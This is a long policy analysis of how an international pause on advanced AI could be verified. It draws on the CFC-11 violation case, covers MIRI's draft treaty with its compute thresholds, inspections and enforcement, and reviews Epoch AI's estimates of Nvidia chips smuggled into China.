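The Montreal Protocol, which every country has ratified, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under its rules, production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for uses that release them into the air ended worldwide by 2010. Manufacturers had used one of them, CFC-11, to make insulating foam, and it still supplies about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere.

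Scientists discovered the violation by measuring the air at remote stations around the world, as Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only about 1.0 a year in 2015–2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres, which grows when northern countries emit more, had widened by half. In autumn, air reaching the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii carried CFC-11 together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia, a pattern the observatory had not recorded before 2013. Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate the extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

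Montzka and colleagues considered innocent explanations for the apparent increase. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of it. CFC-11 also leaks from old foam, but this could explain the rise only if the share escaping each year had doubled in 15 years. The group concluded that someone was probably making the gas and not reporting it. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), where several of the group worked, had presented the slowdown at conferences in 2016, when they were still asking whether air movements might explain it. By the time the paper appeared in May 2018, emissions had been high for about five years.

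Once people knew where to look, they found suspects quickly. In June, UN Environment (2018) reported that the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had pointed to eight factories in China. In July, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11. The companies' executives described this as common practice in the industry.

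*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) gives EIA's explanation of why small foam makers switched back to CFC-11. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings. In 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the chemical that had replaced CFC-11 in foam, and prices rose. The authorities closely supervised about 50 licensed producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, but had far less control over the many small companies that used them. Inspectors could not easily spot CFC-11 either, because suppliers sold it already blended with other foam ingredients.

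At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation called EIA's accusations baseless but accepted the scientific paper as a serious basis for discussion. Other countries put pressure on China. Japan, for instance, said that continued production might make it hard for Japan to keep paying into the fund that helps developing countries comply, and China had received more from this fund than any other country. By November, China had admitted that its monitoring system was extremely weak.

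Between August and October 2018, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. They also destroyed three hidden production sites in 2018 and 2019, one behind a seafood workshop and two in idle factory buildings, according to the Chinese government's own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). The officials found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at these sites. That is less than 0.2% of one year's illegal production worldwide, even at the low end of the 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). China Daily reported that the authorities had already dealt with 24 cases of illegal manufacture of ozone-depleting substances between 2010 and mid-2018. Local enforcement had therefore caught some offenders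 for years without revealing the scale of the problem.

Measurements from outside China gave a much better idea of it. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations in South Korea and Japan and traced polluted air back along the wind. They attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern mainland China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA (2021) gives the later figures, in thousands of tonnes a year:

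| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Years of high emissions, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Emissions returned to their earlier level within about a year of the discovery. Montzka and colleagues think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably responsible. Other causes may have contributed, because emissions of two related chemicals suggest that Chinese production was already declining during 2017 and 2018, and the national inspection campaign started only in August 2018. The damage to the ozone layer should be small if the improvement lasts.

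The treaty's members never formally blamed China or penalised it. To make a repeat harder, China sent supervisors to all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product, and ordered automatic monitoring of their output. Controlling 16 plants is far easier than testing every foam maker, but air samples still showed emissions of 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year from eastern China in 2021–2022, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. Emissions of another banned gas have fallen, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*. The monitoring network that exposed the cheating is now shrinking, and the World Meteorological Organization warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances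 as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### Why discovery took between five and sixteen years

| | Soviet programme | Khan network | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained | the Soviet military | governments buying centrifuges, and dealers | small private firms |
| Start to discovery | 1974 to 1989 | about 1987 to 2003 | about 2013 to 2018 |
| Routine inspections | none | declared nuclear material | national checks, mostly of licensed producers |
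| What exposed it | a defector | spies, a seized ship and a buyer's disclosure | air measurements, then undercover investigators |

In all three cases, the cheating took place where inspectors seldom or never went. Libya had accepted inspections for more than 20 years when the BBC China reached Taranto, but IAEA inspectors mostly visited the sites it had declared. A pause would have the same gap if inspectors checked only declared data centres. Inspecting declared sites is still useful, because it forces a cheat to run a separate, more expensive secret project.

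Defectors can reveal things that instruments cannot detect, such as a programme's purpose, but nobody can predict when one will come forward. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, and 15 years passed before a senior scientist defected and described it. A project with a few hundred AI researchers could presumably keep a secret for the year or so it might need. But Soviet scientists could rarely travel. Secrecy would be harder in a country whose engineers move freely between employers and attend conferences abroad.

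Physical traces helped most when foreigners could collect them without permission. The Soviet authorities controlled the hospitals in Sverdlovsk, but CFC-11 from China drifted to South Korea and Hawaii. Even then, scientists took years to distinguish new production from natural variation and leaks of old CFC-11.

How much the state gained from cheating affected what happened after discovery more than it affected how long discovery took. China's government gained very little from cheaper foam and had a reputation to protect, so it cracked down on the foam makers. The Soviet government was itself cheating, and it hid evidence, lied about the outbreak and continued for another decade. Under a pause, chip smugglers defying a government that supports the agreement would resemble the foam makers, and exposure might be enough to stop them. If the government itself ran the secret project, the Soviet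 case would be the better guide.

In Gan's example, the parties need about a 32% chance of finding a secret project within 12 months. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same every year. If discovery takes 15 years on average, as it did for the Soviet programme, the chance of it happening within 12 months is about 6%. If it takes five years, as with CFC-11, the chance is about 18%. To reach 32%, the average would have to be about two and a half years. One case is a poor guide to an average, and a pause would probably have more monitoring than any of these treaties had. But the parties would need to find a secret project faster than the scientists who tracked CFC-11, and about six times as fast as those who relied on a Soviet defector.

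The true averages may be worse, since researchers can study only discovered violations. A programme that stayed secret until its government closed it would not appear in the record. CFC-11 is a rare case in which scientists can tell that they have missed some sources. Eastern China accounts for about 60% of the fall in global emissions by 2019, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Scientists have not located the sources of the rest, because too few stations cover other parts of the world. They know of these emissions only because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, which lets them subtract the known sources from a worldwide total. They could not do this for hidden laboratories, which produce no such total.

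Conversely, looking only at broken treaties can make cheating seem more common than it is, because states that kept their promises, or decided not to cheat for fear of discovery, cause no scandal. Even the Montreal Protocol had nearly full compliance before 2018. The three cases are good evidence that large secret violations can last for years, but they cannot be used to estimate how often states cheat or how likely a violation would be under a pause.

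### How AI chips compare with pathogens, centrifuges and gases

AI chips are much easier to control than pathogens because they don't multiply. A government can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also need. But a data centre can provide a similar cover story, since it can switch between permitted services and forbidden training much as Biopreparat's plants could switch between civilian and military work.

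Centrifuges are the closest match to AI chips. Both are precisely manufactured goods that a programme needs in large numbers, and dealers can move both in ordinary shipping containers through countries with weak controls. Middlemen have already smuggled Nvidia chips into China. But Khan's network could send drawings to an engineering firm in Malaysia and have new parts made there. A chip dealer cannot do this, because only a few factories can make advanced chips. Cutting off the supply would therefore hurt a chip network more than it would have hurt Khan's.

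In other ways chip smugglers have the advantage. Centrifuge parts have few innocent buyers, whereas companies all over the world buy AI chips legally, and a few thousand could go unnoticed among millions. Libya bought centrifuge parts for years and still could not enrich uranium on any scale, but a buyer with competent engineers could put finished chips to work within weeks. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, while a forbidden training run leaves no comparable residue on a chip. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and it later concluded that most of them had probably come from Pakistan on imported equipment.

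Chips also lack the kind of global signal that exposed the CFC-11 cheats. They use electricity and give off heat, which may help inspectors find a large undeclared data centre, but these signals are local and resemble those of other industry. A monitoring station in Hawaii could not measure the world's total of illegal training. The most useful parallel with CFC-11 is in the supply chain. China's supervision of 16 carbon tetrachloride plants follows the same reasoning as Koopmanschap and Barten's plan to track chips from the factory.

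That kind of control works only on new supply. At the start of 2020, existing foam and equipment held well over a million tonnes of CFC-11, and scientists did not know the exact amount. This uncertainty made illegal production harder to prove, because the emissions might have come from old foam. A pause would face the same problem if nobody knew how many chips existed when it began. Inspectors who found an unregistered cluster might be unable to tell whether its owner had hidden the chips before the agreement or smuggled them in afterwards. Existing chips would have to be counted before the pause, while their owners still had little reason to hide them.

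## A draft treaty to halt advanced AI, and its answer to cheating

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for MIRI, begins with such a count. It is the most detailed pause proposal to deal with hidden and smuggled chips. The treaty would halt work on more capable AI, possibly for decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet, and that the United States would give up its lead under it.

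The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, and it could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the thresholds, subject to a veto by either government. Other countries could join the treaty, but would have no vote unless the two founders admitted them to the council.

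### What governments and developers would have to do

Each government would first have 120 days to find every covered cluster of AI chips on its territory, list the chips and their locations, and bring them into declared sites. The rule covers chips that share a site or a fast network and together have more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A separate limit on a cluster's memory is meant to stop developers from spreading a training run over many small sites.

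Owners would keep their chips, but those with clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move them to larger sites and use them remotely. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are once inspectors had equipped them for monitoring. Any later move would need 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could write chips off as scrap and repair them in secret.

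The 120-day deadline looks too short even by the draft's own estimates. An appendix gives inspectors one day to reach clusters above 10,000 H100e, ten days for those above 1,000 and 100 days for those above 100, but two years for the rest.

Developers could train models with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to show their code and data to the technical body in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP, because companies have published many powerful models that nobody can take back.

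Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to each other fairly freely. But sales of chipmaking machines would need American and Chinese consent, because otherwise a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the computing needed to train a model would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without oversight.

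They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But a small group looking for a new method might need only ordinary computers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points because other countries could hardly check compliance.

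### Why the thresholds are so low

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with three other proposals that set thresholds: *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI; Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*; and PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Some of the limits are speeds in FLOP per second, which the table converts into H100e.

| | MIRI | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
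|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Monitors or licenses training above | 10²² FLOP | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | banned above 10²³ FLOP | – | licence if it adds capability | – |
| Monitors or licenses computing above | 16 H100e | – | about 100 H100e | about 1,000 H100e |
| Bans computing above | – | – | about 10,000 H100e | about 100,000 H100e |

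MIRI's limit is well below the frontier. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Breaking a low limit takes few smuggled chips, but a cheat gains little from a model worse than those already in use. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach MIRI's two limits and the 10²⁷ FLOP at which *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would ban training. It uses the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic.

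| Hidden chips (H100e) | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 117 days |

A training run on a thousand smuggled H100s could therefore break MIRI's ban in under two weeks, but a run a thousand times as large would take decades on the same chips. With known methods, the smaller run would gain the violator little. If research continued and methods improved threefold each year, that thousandfold margin would disappear in a little over six years.

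Further training of existing models is a more immediate worry. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips and a copy of a powerful model could reach the 10²³ limit in just over a day and then keep training for months. The low threshold for new models provides no safety margin in this case, because the starting model is already at or near the frontier.

### Checking declared chips

Once chips are in declared sites, inspectors must be able to tell permitted work from forbidden training. The draft lists resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what their chips had done, and inspectors would repeat some of that work.

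Repeating a sample takes much less computing than repeating everything. If the results match, inspectors can be fairly confident in the declaration. They then add up the declared chip-hours and check that too few remain for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that repeating the work requires a data centre that both sides trust, because the work may contain company or military secrets.

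Network limits avoid that problem. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, whereas a model answering users in text sends out very little data. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. They are more doubtful about power measurements, which a well-resourced state could probably learn to fake.

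They expect most of the tools they examine to need years of development, though physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similar conclusion after 18 interviews with experts. They propose six largely separate kinds of check. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. States could start using these three soon, but it is unclear how effective they would be. A determined state could probably get around the current technical tools.

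*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most hopeful assessment. It rates rules on AI development in data centres as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort by states. In the proposed scheme, equipment in the data centre turns each piece of data into a short code that does not reveal the data. The operator later submits the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there checks that the data match the code and that the work obeyed the rules, without showing either side the other's secrets.

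Harack and colleagues reach this finding on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in training methods and training that developers can easily spread over many small sites. But it is a judgement about designs that nobody has yet tried at scale. It is also not independent of the treaty, since Scher co-wrote both. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so their confidence does not extend to clusters just above MIRI's limit of 16 chips.

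If the treaty came into force before the verification tools were ready, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. This would work technically, because inspectors can easily confirm that a machine has no power. But it would interrupt services that companies and the public depend on, so governments would be under pressure to accept weaker checks.

The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Inspectors might also have to find out what permitted models were working on. Scher and colleagues consider this much more difficult than detecting a training run.

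### Smugglers, insiders and surprise inspections

These checks don't cover chips that a state has not declared. Scher and colleagues want governments to start watching smuggling networks, repair shops and informal resellers before the treaty takes effect. Police would pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity at monitored sites, to give holders of smuggled chips an alternative to the black market.

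Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine, only the MIRI draft and one other include measures to detect the illicit chip trade. The MIRI draft also includes six of the eight methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list for finding hidden computing sites, while the proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include none.

Sting operations should work against dealers who defy their own government, but they are of little use when the government itself is buying the chips. Scher and colleagues see them mainly as a tool for domestic police, because undercover work in another country would violate its sovereignty.

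The draft relies more on insiders to expose secret state projects. Members would have to protect anyone who reported hidden chips or forbidden research, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A government that runs a secret project is unlikely to protect an employee who exposes it, so asylum abroad is probably the most valuable of these promises. It covers families because a government could otherwise threaten relatives who stayed behind. The draft does not offer rewards, which might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

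Members could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then the inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but each needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The host must also approve the inspectors.

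The same rule applies when the council decides whether a country has broken the treaty. The other side could learn something from a refusal and respond to it, but would still not know what was in the building. Taking away the suspect's vote would solve this problem, but it might lead both governments not to sign. In his talk, Scher worried that the United States and China might each divert some chips to a secret project. If they did, both would have reason to keep the veto.

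### From sanctions to force

Countries outside the treaty would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, because members would normally refuse to sell either. They could still rent computing power from members, under monitoring. These terms would give most countries a good reason to join.

Members could respond to a country that was trying to build superintelligence by imposing sanctions, freezing assets, banning travel and appealing to the UN Security Council. If those measures failed, or in an emergency, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy data centres by military force. A member could do this without the council's permission, provided that it had credible evidence, published its reasons and stopped once the threat was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

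These rules partly make up for the veto on inspections, but they do so by letting states move quickly from suspicion to unilateral action. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run of just over 10²⁴ FLOP, too small to match many existing models, could therefore in principle trigger the procedure, although any attack must be necessary and proportionate. The council would review an attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto criticism of their own attacks.

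Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer attack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. They also cite North Korea, which continued its nuclear weapons programme despite UN sanctions. These cases suggest that threats of force are credible against weaker countries without nuclear weapons, but much less so against the United States or China.

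The paper argues that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act. That may be true, and a government that believed its rival was about to kill everyone might accept a risk of war. But the threat is needed most against a government that thinks it can control superintelligence. That government would see an attack on its data centre as ordinary aggression, and its earlier promise not to retaliate would do little to restrain it.

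The draft mentions a less dangerous penalty outside its main text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's declared chips. A state caught with a few thousand hidden chips would then risk losing millions of declared ones, so the penalty L would be large even without bombs. But each government would be giving its main rival the power to damage its economy, and would have to trust that no hacker could use the switch.

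### Would a nuclear power let inspectors in?

Nuclear powers have accepted intrusive foreign inspections before, which is good evidence against the claim that great powers never allow them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could spend 13 years watching the gates of former missile factories, weighing and scanning vehicles. The START I treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and the two sides shared data from missile tests.

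Data centres are harder to inspect. The missile inspectors stayed outside the factories and the vehicles, but an inspector at the gate of a data centre cannot tell what its chips are computing. Inspectors who go inside may learn about valuable models or military plans. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff, and think tools now in development could greatly reduce it.

Scher and colleagues try to make inspection acceptable by allowing more automatic monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive sites. But a military data centre is also the natural place for a secret project, judging by the closed laboratories of Russia's defence ministry. Until the automatic tools are reliable, a government must either expose its secrets to inspectors or accept that its rival could hide a project at a similar site.

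Gathering chips in declared sites creates another conflict with state interests, because other countries could more easily disable chips that are all in known places. The paper counts this as an advantage, but a defence ministry would see it as a vulnerability. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. The authors know of no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict. These terms give a government that might one day want to leave a strong reason not to join.

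China has a particular reason to object because it is behind in chipmaking, and the limits on research would stop it from catching up by improving its own processes. In return, it could buy chips from other members more freely than it can now. Whether Beijing would accept depends on how much it trusts the supply to continue.

### Compliance inside China and the United States

Even a government that intends to honour the treaty must get its officials and companies to obey. *A Narrow Path*, which begins with a 20-year moratorium, relies on national regulators independent enough of politics to close projects, revoke licences and dissolve companies. China has no regulators of this kind. The Communist Party can overrule its agencies, which often enforce rules in bursts when the leadership makes an issue a priority. If the leadership wanted a laboratory to succeed, a regulator could come under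 pressure to overlook a training run or accept a misleading test.

Local governments have their own reasons to ignore violations, because officials gain from the growth and investment that an AI company or a large data centre brings. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

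Laboratories might also evade the rules without government help. A company could train several models below the limit on grey-market chips, pass an audit of its paperwork, and then combine the models into a more capable system. Its internal safety committee might not be independent enough to object.

The MIRI draft is less exposed to these problems than *A Narrow Path*, because American inspectors would work at Chinese sites and the United States would assess Chinese compliance itself. In China's civil nuclear industry, IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries, and by most accounts the arrangement is a success, so competent officials and outside checks may matter more than formal independence. But small clusters would remain a weakness, since foreign inspectors can't easily find them and would depend on local officials to report them.

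China's incentive to comply could also weaken, even with better regulators. As long as China needs foreign chips, losing access to them is a real penalty for cheating. That penalty shrinks as its own chip factories improve, so a treaty that China had good reason to keep when it signed might become worth breaking a few years later.

In the United States, a ban on research may conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before a final ruling. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what would happen to the treaty if an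 American researcher sued and won.

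## Nvidia chips smuggled into China

The count of chips at the start of a pause would have to include many that Chinese buyers obtained in breach of American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Each step gave Chinese companies more reason to look for other suppliers.

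On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had obeyed the rules. The trade's importance for a pause depends on how large it is and whether it could survive a ban that China also enforced.

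### The main cases

The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with it, including a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw's trial has been moved to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

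The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Supermicro sent to an intermediary in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say most of them went on to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. These details come from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's computing power. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme was real, but it does not establish how much reached China.

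Megaspeed International, a cloud provider in Singapore, bought its chips openly. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or in transit. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, and refers to a federal indictment alleging that the company helped divert technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

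Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, though Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senators also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials allege to be a Chinese spy. He said he did not believe the allegation and denied sharing sensitive information with her. The case raises doubts about relying on a chipmaker to police its own customers, but it does not help locate the missing chips.

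Trade and procurement records show much smaller deals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about as much as eight or nine H100s.

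Together, these purchases and shipments come to about 0.6% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. The true figures are almost certainly higher, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and its procurement data cover about six months. The records are good evidence that restricted chips still reach Chinese institutions by several routes, but they are of little use for estimating the size of the trade.

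Several kinds of check failed in these cases. According to prosecutors, Supermicro's buyer could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, so comparing its orders with its premises should have raised suspicion. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators used decoys to deceive inspectors. In another reported case, an order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet the broker was supplying a customer in China. Even an accurate inspection cannot show where the chips will be a month later. C4ADS therefore wants sellers and governments to keep checking on buyers after the sale.

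### A grey market inside China

Dealers in China can advertise restricted chips because Chinese law allows their sale, even if smugglers broke American law to supply them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings. The quantities on offer suggested a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

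Buyers of smuggled chips pay a premium, but not a prohibitive one. Epoch AI thinks that resale prices could be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, a buyer paid $103 million for equipment with a list price of about $50 million. In another, the buyer paid $230 million for equipment worth $180 million, a premium of only 28%. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Weak demand may have contributed to the low rents, but they are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

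Most reported orders are far too small for the largest training runs. Many dealers sold a few dozen chips a month, while others described orders of 200 or 300 and occasionally 2,000. The largest deal by a broker in Epoch AI's list was for 4,800 H100s. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run on those chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half days, but would need almost seven years to reach 10²⁷.

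### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and considers the true figure 90% likely to lie between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It made two estimates, one from chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other from chips on sale in China. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and records the range of results.

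The diversion model starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips are B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and each counts as about two and a half H100s. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total.

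Epoch AI then reduces these figures, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes that the reporting in general is about 80% accurate. Finally, it scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, using a median detection rate of 25%.

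Middle values give a rough version of the calculation. Three quarters of the Supermicro total is about 106,000 H100e, half of the Megaspeed total is about 55,000, and the other cases add about 30,000. Reducing the sum by a fifth leaves 153,000 H100e. If this is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

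The detection rate matters more than anything else in the model. Applied to the same 153,000, different rates give very different totals:

| Share of smuggling that came to light | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI gives the range for this rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are almost the same, so the discrepancy mainly affects the lowest plausible totals. A larger problem is that the 25% figure is based partly on detection rates for other offences, about 25% for tax evasion and about 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling, and points out that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

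The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of these ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which would bring the total smuggled to about 146,000. A few very large dealers could make the total much higher.

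For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20–200 dealers because journalists published fewer counts. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States had restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through one reseller. Over both years, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

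Epoch AI combines the models by taking a weighted average of their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion model because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both models produce some very high values, and averaging these with more ordinary ones raises the median.

Averaging also narrows the interval, on the assumption that the two models' errors tend to cancel out. That is only partly sound, because the models share some evidence. Five smaller cases appear in both sets, and some of the Supermicro servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones prosecutors describe. If the reports exaggerated those cases, both models' estimates would be too high. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the interval.

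### How the estimate compares with others

Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100e as roughly a third of China's computing power. By its figures, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips would make up 19% of the total at the low end of the interval and 57% at the high end.

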